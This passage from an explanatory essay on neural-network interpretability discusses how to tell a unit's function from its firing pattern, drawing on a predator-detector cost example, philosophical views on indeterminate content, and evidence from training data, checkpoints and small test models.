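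The made-up unit with 8% precision shows how large this effect can be. Suppose its feature is a predator, each needless escape does 1 point of harm, and each missed predator does 100. The unit's 9,990 false alarms and 100 misses do 19,990 points of harm in total. Never fleeing would mean missing all 1,000 predators, which would do 100,000 points of harm. The unit's function could therefore still be to detect predators. Low precision shows that a label poorly describes when a unit fires, but the label may still describe the unit's function.

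Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's argument also applies to artificial networks when the only evidence is the finished network's activity. It doesn't rule out finding evidence about function elsewhere. Biologists could investigate the food supply of the sea creature's ancestors, and a network's training data are usually much easier to investigate.

There may sometimes be no single right answer about what a unit represents. The philosopher Karl Bergman argues that some representations are indeterminate, much as there may be no exact number of hairs below which a person is bald. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that neither informational nor selection-based theories pick out content as precise as people assume mental representations have. If nothing in training distinguished horses from dark cows, "horse or something that looked like one in the training data"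 may be the most precise label that is still accurate.

### Evidence from training data, checkpoints and small models

The training data can narrow the options. For the horse unit, a researcher would search for dark cows, check how people had labelled them, and estimate how the unit's firing affected the loss on those pictures:

| Dark cows in the training data | Effect of the unit's firing on their loss | What the history supports |
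|---|---|---|
| None | None | No choice between the two labels |
| Labelled "cow" | Raised it | "Horse", with errors on dark cows |
| Labelled "horse" | Lowered it | "Horse or cow at night" |

*Checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training, can show whether training was suppressing a response. If the unit's response to dark cows weakened during training while its response to horses stayed strong, that would suggest the response to cows was an error that training was removing. Ablating the unit at each checkpoint would give direct evidence of whether it helped or hurt on each kind of picture. The researcher has to check that the unit plays the same role at each checkpoint, because a neuron at a given position in the layer can change what it responds to during training.

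Researchers could test their methods on small purpose-built models where they know the answer. For example, a model could receive a noisy signal of a single feature and learn whether to raise an alarm. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and *p* is the probability that the feature is present. The expected penalty is then 1 − *p* for raising the alarm and 100*p* for staying silent, so the best policy is to raise the alarm whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. A well-trained model should therefore contain a unit that often fires when the feature is absent, and the researchers would know that these firings are false alarms.

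A second model could learn to raise the same alarm for either of two unrelated features, so its unit really would have two meanings. The researcher would choose inputs that make both models' units fire in similar patterns, then apply the same labelling method to each. If the method labels both units polysemantic, it can't be trusted to tell errors from second meanings in a chatbot.
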